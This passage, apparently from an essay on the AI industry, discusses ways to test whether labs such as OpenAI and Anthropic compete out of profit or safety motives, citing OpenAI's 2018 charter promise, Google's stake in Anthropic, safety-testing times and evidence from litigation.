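OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a careful project with good values came close to building general-purpose AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Keeping this promise would distinguish the third motive from the first, because a company interested only in profit would not do so. So far neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stopped competing to help the other, but this could be because neither thinks the other is careful enough, or because general-purpose AI is not yet close enough.

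Shared ownership offers another test. Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025, so it receives a small share of Anthropic's gains. If money is the main motive, Google should compete slightly less fiercely with Anthropic than with OpenAI. Researchers could also compare how long each company tested its models when its lead was large and when it was small, adjusting for how much each model had changed.

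Internal documents would probably be better evidence than either test. Much of what we know about Google's payments for default placement, and about how little money it would lose if its search results got worse, comes from evidence the company had to hand over in an antitrust case. If the subscribers' lawsuit gets far enough, AI developers could have to disclose what their executives said privately about slowing down while praising the idea in public.
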